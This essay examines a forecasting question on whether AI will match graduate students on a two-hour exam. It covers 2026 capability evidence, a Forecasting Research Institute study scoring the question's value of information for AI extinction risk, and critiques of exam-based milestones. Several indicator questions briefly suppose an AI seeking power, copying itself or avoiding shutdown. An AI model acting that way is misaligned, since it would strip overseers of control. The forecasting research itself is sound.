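| Parity, Manifold | Before 2030 | The author's own estimate | 74% (May 2026) |
| The bet, Metaculus | End of 2029 | Kapor wins | 85% (October 2025) |
| The bet, Manifold | End of 2029 | Kapor wins | 60% (July 2025) |

### Would a machine pass in December 2026?

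AI systems already do very well on tests that resemble the exam, such as GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than random guessing, but 18 months later the best reasoning models outperformed PhD-level experts. Those experts should be at least as good at such questions as the exam's physics student.

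In mathematics the machine would have an even larger advantage. By September 2026 AI had won olympiad gold, solved nearly all of FrontierMath and settled a Millennium Prize problem. FrontierMath is a better guide to the exam than the prize problem, because it consists of set questions with definite answers. A developer can let its systems work on a famous problem for much longer than two hours. Interviewers would struggle to find mathematics that a graduate student could do in two hours and the machine could not.

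The computer science student would probably lose too. METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks had already passed three hours by May 2026, and the exam lasts only two. The short exam also hides the models' weakness at storing long-term memories, since a candidate only has to remember the past two hours.

The students' best hope is that the interviewers choose questions that favour them. Puzzles that are easy for people but hard for machines used to be plentiful. ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles, was designed around that difference, but in October 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the year's best AI score on it to be 96.5%. Interviewers might do better with live video or sound, or with a game they had just invented.

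On this evidence, the best systems of December 2026 would probably pass if the students could not use AI. The result is harder to predict under the original terms, because students who copied from a good chatbot might get almost the same marks as the machine. Nobody seems to have held the exam. If a machine could already pass, most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether anyone will organise the exam and how hard the interviewers will try to catch the machine out.

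Passing the exam would not meet most of the other definitions of parity. The exam involves no physical work and sets no limit on what the machine may cost. No task lasts longer than an afternoon, and the interviewers choose the tasks, so the machine never has to find a worthwhile problem, learn a job over several months or get on with colleagues. The machine has to beat three science students, not nurses, managers or electricians.

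Models that would probably beat the students still do much worse at real work, such as OpenAI's longer research tasks and the office tasks in Hong's tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses "parity" for the point when AI systems can together do almost all the mental work of research, and considers it likely within two decades. The GPQA scores are good evidence that a machine could pass Anthony's exam, but much weaker evidence for parity in that sense.

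The question's text adds that a pass would show the human participants to be "effectively superfluous". That would be true for answering exam questions, but a laboratory that employed the physics student might still want someone to choose a worthwhile experiment and build it.

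## The study that measured what the parity question is worth

Someone who worries about AI may care whether a machine can beat three graduate students mainly because of what that would mean for human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify this connection. It included the parity question in a project, run from May 2022 to October 2023, on indicator questions, which are nearer-term questions whose answers might change a person's estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

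McCaslin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions than the ones people already forecast on public sites. They included the parity question as an example of those existing questions.

### From interviews to questions

The researchers first chose an ultimate question, U: whether the world's population will fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. They then interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction and suggested events that would change that estimate a lot if they happened by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The institute promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

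The researchers found their experts through the study's funder and their own contacts. They had hoped for a mix of views but mostly got people who were worried. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in the institute's 2022 tournament had said 3%.

Most interviewees described events loosely, and a team of writers turned the descriptions into questions with resolution criteria. One expert imagined a world in which AI was earning huge sums, making it safe was hard, and politicians paid little attention. The writers' version has two conditions, which must both hold within three years of when the world has spent $1 trillion on computing for machine learning. More than half of a panel of experts must strongly agree that making AI safe looks difficult, and mentions of AI safety in the US Congress must never have come close to the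 number for Covid in 2021.

The interviews led to 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the worried experts well, ranked the questions as they thought those experts would. The researchers kept eleven questions. Most had scored well with one group or seemed likely to account for the disagreement between the groups, but the researchers picked two at random from the bottom half to check how well the filter worked.

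They then added two Metaculus questions without putting them through the filter. One was the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, the site's most popular AI question that would resolve around 2030. The other was the parity question, its most popular AI question that would resolve later.

### The two groups

In July 2023, the same eight superforecasters answered all thirteen questions in the main survey, spending about 20 minutes on each. On average they gave a 0.25% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. They already knew the arguments, because they had debated the subject at length with worried experts in another of the institute's projects.

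The eleven experts in the survey gave an average of 16.8%. They had less time, so each answered only three or six questions, picked at random. Only four answered the question about parity. The researchers recruited these experts from the candidates for the earlier debate. The funder and the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction risks, had suggested those candidates.

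"Expert" means something much narrower in this study than in the AI Impacts surveys. All but one of the experts put the risk at 5% or more, and none of the superforecasters put it much above 1%. Any difference between the groups could come from their training, their forecasting skill, or how dangerous they already thought AI was, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

### How the score works

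A respondent's score for a question depends on three probabilities. P(U) is the chance of extinction that the respondent gave at the start. P(c) is the chance that the indicator question, c, resolves yes, and P(U|c) is the chance of extinction if it does. The survey did not have to ask for the chance of extinction after a no, because it follows from the others:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / P(not c)

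A person's estimate after a yes and their estimate after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average to their present estimate. Someone who would raise their estimate after a yes must therefore lower it after a no. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a person who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that would raise that estimate to 0.1%.

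The value of information (VOI) is

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no question,

KL(q ‖ p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the old belief and q the new one. This has a simple meaning in terms of the logarithmic score. Someone who has moved from p to q now expects the old forecast to score worse than the new one, and KL is the size of that expected difference. It is zero if the belief has not moved, and positive if it has moved in either direction.

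VOI weights each divergence by the probability of the answer that would cause it, so an answer that would greatly change someone's view but will almost certainly never come adds very little to VOI. Relative risk, P(U|c) / P(U), leaves out that probability and measures only how much a yes would multiply the estimate.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write the same quantity in a second way, as the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecaster is:

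H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

It is also the logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from their own forecast. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

The most informative question anyone could ask about extinction is the ultimate question itself, since its answer would remove all the uncertainty. Its VOI is H(P(U)), so the researchers divide by that to get the percent of maximum VOI:

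POM VOI = VOI / H(P(U))

A score of 5% means that learning the answer would, on average, remove 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, a blog post by one of the study's co-authors, gives the VOI calculation as a few lines of code. (The code uses base-10 logarithms although its comments promise bits, which need base 2. This makes no difference to POM VOI, because the base cancels out in the division.)

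### Working out a score for parity

An expert with the group's average views would give extinction a 16.8% chance, the parity question a 60% chance of resolving yes, and the relative risk a value of 1.4. A yes would raise the expert's estimate of extinction to 16.8% × 1.4, or 23.5%, and a no would lower it to (16.8% − 0.6 × 23.5%) / 0.4, or 6.7%.

The superforecasters gave parity a 53% chance, but their average relative risk was 1.0. A relative risk of exactly 1 means that neither answer to the parity question would change the forecaster's belief about extinction, so the score is zero. The table therefore uses an invented superforecaster with a relative risk of 1.2 to show what a modest change of mind is worth to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely.

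| | Expert | Superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 16.8% | 0.25% |
| P(c) | 60% | 53% |
| Relative risk | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| P(U) after a yes | 23.5% | 0.30% |
| P(U) after a no | 6.7% | 0.19% |
| KL after a yes | 0.0147 | 0.000047 |
| KL after a no | 0.0451 | 0.000069 |
| VOI | 0.0269 | 0.000057 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.453 | 0.0175 |
| POM VOI | 5.9% | 0.33% |

About two-thirds of the expert's VOI comes from the possibility that the answer is no. A no is less likely than a yes, so it has to move the estimate further. It would lower the estimate by ten percentage points, while a yes would raise it by seven.

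A yes would actually leave this expert less certain than before, because 23.5% is closer to 50% than 16.8% is. Entropy would rise from 0.453 to 0.545. After a no it would fall to 0.246. The weighted average of the two is 0.426, which is 0.027 below the starting point and matches the VOI in the table. (A footnote in the study treats KL and the fall in entropy as equal for a yes on its own. They are equal only on average over both answers, but the mistake does not affect the scores.)

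The expert's VOI is about 470 times the superforecaster's, but the expert's POM VOI, which divides VOI by its maximum, is only 18 times as large. McCaslin and colleagues say that POM VOI does not penalise people for starting with a low estimate of the risk.

That is only partly right. If the superforecaster had given the expert's other two answers, 60% and 1.4, the score would have been 2.0%, a third of the expert's. An estimate of 0.25% could in principle rise 400-fold, so a 40% rise removes little of the uncertainty, whereas an estimate of 16.8% can rise only about sixfold. Two people who would change their estimates by the same proportion in response to parity can therefore get different scores, and this must account for some of the gap between the study's two groups.

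### What the two groups answered

The superforecasters' mean score for the parity question was 0.14%, which ranked it 16th of 23 questions. Ten of the 23 came from a follow-up survey, in which seven of the superforecasters rated another eight popular questions from public sites and another two of the interview questions. One of those two interview questions scored highest, at 6.34%, about 45 times the parity question's score.

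The experts' mean score for parity was 4.19%, which ranked it third among the thirteen questions they saw. Even for them, learning the answer would leave about 96% of the uncertainty.

| Indicator question | Superforecasters: POM VOI | Relative risk | Experts: POM VOI | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
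| By 2030 AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or movement | 3.55% | 13 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| By 2050 developers shut down a costly AI that was seeking power | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
| By 2070 spending is high, safety is hard and politicians ignore it | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| No safe AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |
| Kurzweil wins the bet with Kapor | 0.27% | 1.1 | 0.15% | 0.8 |
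| Parity before 2040 | 0.14% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 1.4 |
| By 2030 AI does a good deal of companies' buying | 0.02% | 1.0 | 0.98% | 1.6 |

The published scores do not match those calculated from averages because the researchers scored each person separately and then took the mean. This is why the superforecasters' score for parity is above zero even though their average relative risk rounds to 1.0. If seven people would not change their forecasts at all and one had a relative risk of 1.37, the mean score would be 0.14% and the average relative risk would be just under 1.05. A group in which some people would raise their forecasts and others would lower them could give the same figures.

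The mismatch can be large. For the question about there being no safe AGI by 2070, the experts' average answers give a score of 4.8%, whereas the researchers averaged individual scores and got 14.71%. For parity, the average answers give 5.9%, which is higher than the published 4.19%. We therefore cannot tell from the average answers what a typical member of either group believed.

The parity question ranked high among experts partly because of its date. The experts' scores averaged 5.9% for questions about 2040 or later and 0.63% for questions about 2030. The difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and persisted when any one question or respondent was removed. The parity question scored higher than every 2030 question but below the average for the later ones.

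The ranking could also have depended on who happened to see which question, because an expert who gave everything high scores would make any question look informative. To check for this, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each score lay above or below that person's average. By this measure, the parity question came fifth for the experts, at only 0.11 standard deviations above average, and last of the thirteen for the superforecasters.

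The rank of third out of thirteen covers only questions the experts rated, and they never rated most of the 75 interview questions. The colleagues who filtered the questions in their place were poor judges of what the experts would find informative about 2030. The question about companies' buying was drawn at random from the bottom half, yet the experts ranked it second of the seven for that year. The colleagues did moderately well on the later questions.

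### Scores that depend on one person

The superforecasters' second-highest score, for AI systems depriving people of assets or votes, shows how much one respondent can influence a result. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance by 2030 and would have raised their estimated chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Worlds where the event happened therefore accounted for half of their original extinction estimate (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of 0.1%).

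That produces a score of 25%. The other seven superforecasters gave the event a much higher probability, 18% on average, but would hardly have changed their estimates. Their scores must have averaged about 0.5% to give the published mean of 3.55%.

The top question also owed its place to a single superforecaster. The filter, which ranked questions by the superforecasters' median score, had originally rejected it. One high score can barely affect a median, but the published ranking uses the mean. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean on the grounds that an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction among forecasters. That is reasonable, but seven people are too few to tell whether an outlier represents a faction or just one person's unusual view.

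The experts' score for parity depends even more on individual answers, because only four experts responded. Their mean of 4.19% could have come from four scores of about 4%, or from one of 14% and three just under 1%, in which case most of the experts would have found the question fairly uninformative.

No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group after the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, up to a limit of 1. For the superforecasters, every corrected p-value was 1. For the experts, the lowest was 0.638, between their highest- and lowest-ranked later questions. The study therefore does not establish that parity is more informative to experts than the fourth-ranked question, or less informative to superforecasters than the fifteenth.

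The researchers also simulated slightly different samples of respondents. Parity scored higher than other later questions in 56% of these comparisons for the experts and 17% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' low rating looks more secure than the experts' high one, as one would expect with twice as many superforecasters as experts responding.

One reader, surprised by the result for another question, asked the Forecasting Research Institute why an early disaster would make experts more worried when it might also frighten governments into action. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question and that it was wary of reading too much into any particular number. In the institute's earlier debate, many of the same experts had considered a series of disasters that killed many people or caused great damage, and the worried group said those would lower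 the risk. A different kind of disaster may well deserve a different answer, but the institute could not rule out that the result depended on which few experts happened to get the question.

### Would they give the same answers again?

The superforecasters rated most of the questions twice, spending a minute on each in the filter and, about two months later, 20 minutes on each in the main survey. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In the filter, all of them gave a score of zero to a question about whether revenue from AI would keep doubling every two years, but it ranked second for 2030 in the main survey.

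The person who scored the question about assets and votes at 25% had scored it at 1.8% in the filter. The same person's score for a question about engineered diseases fell from 43% to 1.2%, although the writers had finished the wording between the two scores.

The correlation for the later questions was much higher, at 0.99, but the same superforecaster's extreme score for the top question dominated both rounds, and a single extreme pair of answers can produce a very high correlation by itself. For most of the other later questions, the correlations were only between 0.1 and 0.4.

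A quick guess and a considered answer should differ somewhat, so these figures may exaggerate how unstable people's views are. They provide no direct evidence about parity, which was not in the first round, or about the experts, who did not answer twice.

The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction itself also rose, from 0.25% to 0.94% by early 2024, mostly because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%. The other five who answered again had not changed their minds.

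### The difficulty of conditional forecasts

Part of the instability may come from the task. To rate the parity question, respondents had to estimate the chance of extinction in a world where a machine had passed the exam, and keep that estimate consistent with their other answers. Many gave inconsistent answers at first. For example, someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and parity a 60% chance cannot give extinction after parity a 10% chance, because 60% of 10% is 6%, which is more than the 5% total. The survey checked for such contradictions and asked people to revise their answers.

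A milder inconsistency would have passed the check and could still distort the score. Karin, an invented expert, initially gives extinction a 10% chance and parity a 60% chance, and says she would raise extinction to 15% if the answer on parity were yes. From these numbers, the formula gives a 2.5% chance of extinction for a no, and her score is 7.6%.

But suppose she would have said 8% after a no, if anyone had asked. Thinking about parity has in effect raised her overall estimate to 12.2% (0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 8%). Starting from that estimate, her score is only 1.6%. The survey did not let respondents revise their first estimate, so it would have counted her second thoughts about extinction as information from the parity question.

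Molly describes people changing their overall estimate in this way and sees it as useful. In one example, considering a related event moves an estimate from 10% to 13%. The published code accepts a separate answer for the no case and does not force the four numbers to be consistent, on the theory that a question must be informative if thinking about it changed your mind. That is a fair reason to think about a question today but a poor reason to wait for its answer, since Karin has already learned what she was going to learn by thinking about it.

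There is little experimental evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are or how best to ask for them, especially when the outcome is up to 77 years away.

### Parity compared with other popular questions

The study's best-known result is that questions from the interviews were, on average, nine times more informative to superforecasters than popular questions from public sites (p = .025). That result covers only questions about 2030. For the later set, which includes the parity question, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

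The evidence for the larger ratio is weaker because so much of the ratio comes from one question. Without that question, which ranked top because of one superforecaster, the ratio for the later set would fall from eleven to less than five. The later set also had only four popular questions: parity (0.14%), whether brain emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence (0.23%), whether the United States will limit computing capacity (0.13%), and whether robots will reach the RoboCup organisation's ultimate goal in football (0.02%). Parity was close to the average of the four.

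The comparison was also somewhat unequal. Nearly all the interview questions had been selected for being informative, partly on the quick judgements of these same superforecasters. The researchers chose the public questions for their popularity, and nobody had written those to be informative about extinction. The result is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to which questions are informative, but weaker evidence that the average interview question is better. The two interview questions that the researchers picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.26% and 0.02%, much like the public ones.

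### Measuring belief changes instead of asking about them

Dai and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original study, have since found a way to measure VOI without asking anyone for a conditional forecast. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and asked eight AI models to suggest, for each one, a question that would resolve sooner. When that question resolved, they compared the average price of the Polymarket bet in the 24 hours before and the 24 hours after. The size of the price change shows how much bettors actually changed their minds.

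The method can score only an average over many questions, because each question gets just one of its two possible answers and nobody sees how the price would have moved after the other. Even then, a price may move because of unrelated news. The best model's questions averaged 0.016 bits, only about twice the result of choosing moments at random.

One of the study's examples shows how much a question's exact wording can matter. After the Louvre jewel theft, the main question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the price substantially, giving the first question a divergence of 0.135 bits. The second scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when bettors had already reacted. The parity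 scores likewise apply to one particular exam, and a question about machines taking over most jobs might have scored very differently with the same respondents.

This method suits extinction by 2100 badly, because nobody who bet on extinction could collect if they were right. Larger groups can still answer the original kind of question. In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues put the ultimate question on Metaculus, along with four of the most informative indicators, which did not include parity. They also posted paired questions that ask for the risk of extinction given each answer to an indicator.

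McCaslin and colleagues also suggest returning to the original respondents as the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their extinction estimates by as much as they predicted. Nobody can do this check for the parity question until someone holds the exam.

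## Why the answer would change some forecasts and not others

In July 2023, the superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study both thought parity before 2040 was slightly more likely than not. Learning that it would happen would have barely changed the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk but raised the experts' by two-fifths. McCaslin and colleagues list parity among four questions that the two groups ranked in nearly opposite ways, but they do not explain why, and they had too few respondents to rule out noise. Any explanation specific to parity is therefore an inference, though some inferences have decent support because the institute had just spent two months studying many of the same people's reasoning about AI.

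### Doubt that capability leads to catastrophe

McCaslin and colleagues do suggest why the groups generally preferred different questions. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts cared more about advanced capabilities and about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The researchers suggest that people who worry less about AI tend to see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that engineers will solve when they need to. People who believe that would not be very worried by a machine that can pass a hard exam.

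The best evidence for this comes from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this collaboration, which the institute ran in April and May 2023. Because all eight superforecasters from the parity study took part, it shows how they reason but is not independent confirmation.

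Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks reading, arguing with each other and forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

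The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but little of that fall was due to the sceptics. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median worried expert 88%. Suppose that only such an AI could cause the catastrophe. The sceptics' medians then imply a risk of about 0.13% if it arrives this century (0.12% / 90%), and the worried group's imply about 23% (20% / 88%). Swapping the two capability forecasts would barely change either group's forecast of catastrophe, so the groups disagree about what happens after such an AI arrives.

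Rosenberg and colleagues trace that disagreement to differing beliefs about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. The worried group's median forecast for the year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A machine that beats three graduate students in the 2030s would therefore come shortly before that displacement on the worried group's timetable, but about four centuries before it on the sceptics'.

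This explains why the sceptics' estimate is low, but a low estimate can still change. Lars, an invented sceptic, thinks AI will have a one-in-20,000 chance of causing extinction each year after it reaches parity. If parity comes in 2035, the risk by 2100 is about 0.32%. If it comes in 2060, the risk is 0.20% because there are fewer dangerous years. Lars gives the early date a 53% chance, so his present estimate is 0.27%, and learning that the early date is right would multiply it by 1.2. Learning which date is right would remove about 0.4% of his uncertainty, nearly three times the superforecasters' actual mean of 0.14%.

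Most of the superforecasters must therefore have believed something more than that catastrophe is unlikely. Perhaps the little danger they saw came mainly from something that parity would not bring much closer, such as people using AI to engineer a disease. Or perhaps some did not bother with small changes, such as from 0.1% to 0.12%. When asked about AI systems depriving many people of assets or votes, which sounds more alarming than an exam, three of the eight superforecasters did not change their estimates and one lowered theirs.

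Their forecasts could change, though. In early 2024 seven of them considered four events together: AI systems depriving people of assets or votes, experts judging extinction-level pathogens feasible, developers shutting down an AI that was seeking power, and AI killing more than a million people without an effective response. If all four happened, their average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the experts' starting estimate of 16.8%.

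Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but that demonstrations of danger would. One of the two groups' best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about progress in many ordinary AI capabilities would narrow it less. Since eight weeks of searching produced nothing much better, a popular question about an exam was unlikely to narrow the gap much.

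The worried experts see greater capability as only part of what it would take for AI to cause extinction. Their side started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. But the experts' average answers imply a 23.5% risk of extinction after a yes on parity, so even then they thought humanity would probably survive the century. In 15 of the 21 expert interviews for the parity study, the expert named something about alignment as one of the best warning signs. Since the worried group already expected very capable AI this century, they would mostly learn from parity by 2040 that there was less time to make it safe.

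A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration supports this reading. The commenter noticed that the worried group began the description of its own position with the idea that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this idea out when they described the same position. Someone who holds the worried group's view would count early parity as one thing going wrong, whereas someone who thinks extinction requires many things to go wrong would count it as one of many steps. The omission is also weak evidence against the researchers' conclusion that the groups understood each other's arguments well.

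### What an exam leaves out

Another possible explanation has more to do with the test than with the forecasters. A pass would show what a machine can do in two hours of questions, but not whether anyone had given it control of anything or whether it would do harm if they had.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a whole, and mention the parity question as an example of a definition based on exam performance. They argue that the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had worked and its effects were immediate. In their view, AGI has neither property. Developers can train a system to do well on any fixed test without making it useful, and useful systems still take decades to spread through an economy.

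Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about catastrophe rests on a distinction between capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning what its surroundings allow it to change. For example, an AI cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher, however much it knows about medicine, unless people let it run experiments on patients. They think people can keep withholding that sort of power however capable AI becomes. Businesses have their own reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and governments can add more.

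If this is why the parity question scored badly, other tests of the same kind should have scored badly too. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet is the obvious comparison, since it also involves hours of questions and answers. The superforecasters did give both questions low scores, but the experts gave parity a score nearly 30 times as high as the bet's. On average, the experts thought a machine winning the bet would make extinction slightly less likely. The later deadline may explain some of the difference, and chance could explain the rest, since only four or five experts answered each question.

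A good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor can accept their distinction between capability and power but doubt that the two will stay separate. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where chief executives can defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. The post objects that such systems sound very much like AGI. They also sound powerful, because an executive who nearly always took the AI's advice would keep the legal authority while the AI made most of the choices. This could happen without anyone losing a struggle, and competitors who deferred less might do worse.

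Narayanan and Kapoor concede a second weakness, which is that AI might learn to improve itself, with no clear limit on the speed. They call for early warning systems in case it does. METR's disputed estimate that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7 is far from an intelligence explosion, but it makes the possibility of self-improvement look more important than it did in 2025.

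Neither reply does much to support the exam. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, AGI by some definition could arrive long before or long after self-improving AI. The best systems of 2026 would probably beat the three students, and they have begun to speed up AI research, but nothing special seems to have happened when they became good enough to pass. Their case against this test is therefore strong, but their broader claim that no threshold matters is much less secure.

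A test whose result is correlated with what matters can be informative even if it causes nothing and measures the wrong thing. A machine's failure in 2039 would be good evidence that progress had stalled, which is why most of the question's value to the experts came from the possibility that the answer would be no.

### An answer that people already expect

People learn little from an answer when everyone already knows what it will be. This can't explain the scores from 2023, because neither group was at all sure of a yes then. But it does mean people would learn less from the answer now, because the Metaculus forecast stands at 96%.

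The table starts from an expert with the group's average views, who gives extinction a 16.8% chance and thinks it 3.5 times as likely after a yes as after a no. It keeps both numbers fixed and changes only the chance of a yes. It is an illustration, since nobody has asked the experts the questions again.

| Chance of a yes | Extinction risk after a yes | After a no | Uncertainty removed (POM VOI) |
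|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.6% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 23.5% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| 96% | 17.3% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

When the probability of a yes is 96%, a yes would raise the expert's estimate by only half a percentage point, while a no would cut it by more than two-thirds. Although a no has only a 4% chance, it accounts for about 97% of the remaining value of getting an answer.

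The illustration holds the expert's overall estimate fixed while parity becomes nearly certain, which would require some reassuring news from elsewhere. Without such news, an expert who still believed in risks of 23.5% after a yes and 6.7% after a no would now put extinction at 22.8%. The score would be 0.7%, so the assumption hardly matters for the result. But this version makes it easier to see that the information came before the exam, because the expert's estimate would already have risen by six points as AI improved, years earlier.

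The 96% figure has problems too, because it mostly reflects what forecasters expect if somebody holds the exam, and the experts may disagree with it. At 90%, the score would still be only a quarter of what it was at 60%.

### Other ultimate questions

The parity question scores low when paired with extinction, but it can score much higher when paired with a different outcome.

On Metaculus, 52 forecasters give a 30% chance that the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050 if the parity question resolves yes, and a 15% chance if it resolves no. If parity has a 60% chance, the overall probability of restrictions is 24%, and learning the answer on parity would remove 2.8% of the uncertainty about them. That is 20 times the superforecasters' mean score for extinction. If parity has a 96% chance, the figure drops to 0.4%, because here too an answer that is already expected removes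 little uncertainty.

Restrictions would presumably make parity harder to reach, and that effect alone would make them more common in worlds without parity. The forecasters must think something outweighs it, most likely that very capable AI would alarm the government into acting. A civil servant who drafts rules for data centres could therefore find the parity question quite useful even while sharing the sceptics' view of extinction.

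The sceptics were also much less sceptical about some other outcomes. In the adversarial collaboration, they gave a median 30% chance that AI would do severe damage within the next thousand years, not far from the worried group's 40%. Severe damage could mean extinction, the loss of half the population, or average self-rated well-being falling below four out of ten. A forecaster who starts at 30% has far more uncertainty to remove than one who starts at 0.25%. If a yes on parity multiplied both estimates by 1.2, the score would be 1.6% for severe damage and 0.33% for extinction. But whether parity comes before or after 2040 should matter less over a thousand years, so the multiplier would probably be smaller.

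### When an answer changes a decision

All these scores measure how much a belief would move. Somebody who has to act may care about a different quantity, which the engineer Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). On Howard's approach, information is worth whatever it adds to the result one can expect from one's choice:

value = expected result if one chooses after learning the answer − expected result if one chooses now

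If every possible answer would lead to the same choice, the information is worth nothing, however much it changes one's mind.

Mina, a hypothetical official, has to protect a country's hospitals against cyberattacks that will become possible when AI reaches parity. A fast programme would cost $40 million and be ready in 2029, while a slow one would cost $10 million and be ready in 2033. If parity arrives before the programme she chooses is ready, the attacks will cost another $100 million.

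| When parity arrives | Chance | Cost of fast programme | Cost of slow programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | $40m | $110m |
| 2036 | 76% | $40m | $10m |
| After 2040 | 4% | $40m | $10m |
| Expected cost | | $40m | $30m |

Without more information, Mina should choose the slow programme. Suppose she could learn today how the parity question will resolve. If the answer is yes, the chance of parity in 2030 rises to 20.8% and the slow programme's expected cost rises to $30.8 million, but it is still the cheaper option. If the answer is no, the slow programme is also the better choice. She would choose it either way, so the answer is worth nothing to her.

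If she learned that parity was coming in 2030, she would switch to the fast programme and save $70 million. There is a 20% chance that parity will come then, so she should be willing to pay up to $14 million to know the year. A forecast that gives a probability for each year would help her far more than a perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer.

The two measures can also diverge on extinction. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration held that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". News that moved this person from 1% to 25% would score extremely high on informativeness but would not change what they wanted governments to do. Even a small shift could matter to someone whose estimate is right at the point where they would start to support an expensive precaution.

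The question may not resolve until the end of 2039, which is too late for most decisions about how to prepare for parity.

### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

Estimates of extinction risk in a world that does not exist yet call for caution for reasons beyond the inconsistencies the survey revealed.

A conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of the condition. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the link between an indicator and extinction to be causal, and they did not ask about causes in the interviews. For example, superforecasters thought on average that extinction would be less likely if there were no safe AGI by 2070. This makes sense because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, a world without safe AGI may well have no AGI at all.

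A no on parity could also have very different causes. Machines might fail the exam in 2039 because the problem turned out to be hard, because governments had imposed strict limits, or because a war had destroyed the chip factories. The experts' 6.7% averages over all of these, so it shouldn't be read as their estimate of what would happen if somebody deliberately delayed parity. A delay that one country imposed on itself might do much less for safety than a problem that nobody could solve.

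The length of time being forecast is another problem. In the Good Judgment project that established the superforecasters' record, the average question was open for only 214 days. McCaslin and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on at least some kinds of question. But those experts did much worse over 25 years than over two, and their questions were about political trends that, unlike AI, moved slowly.

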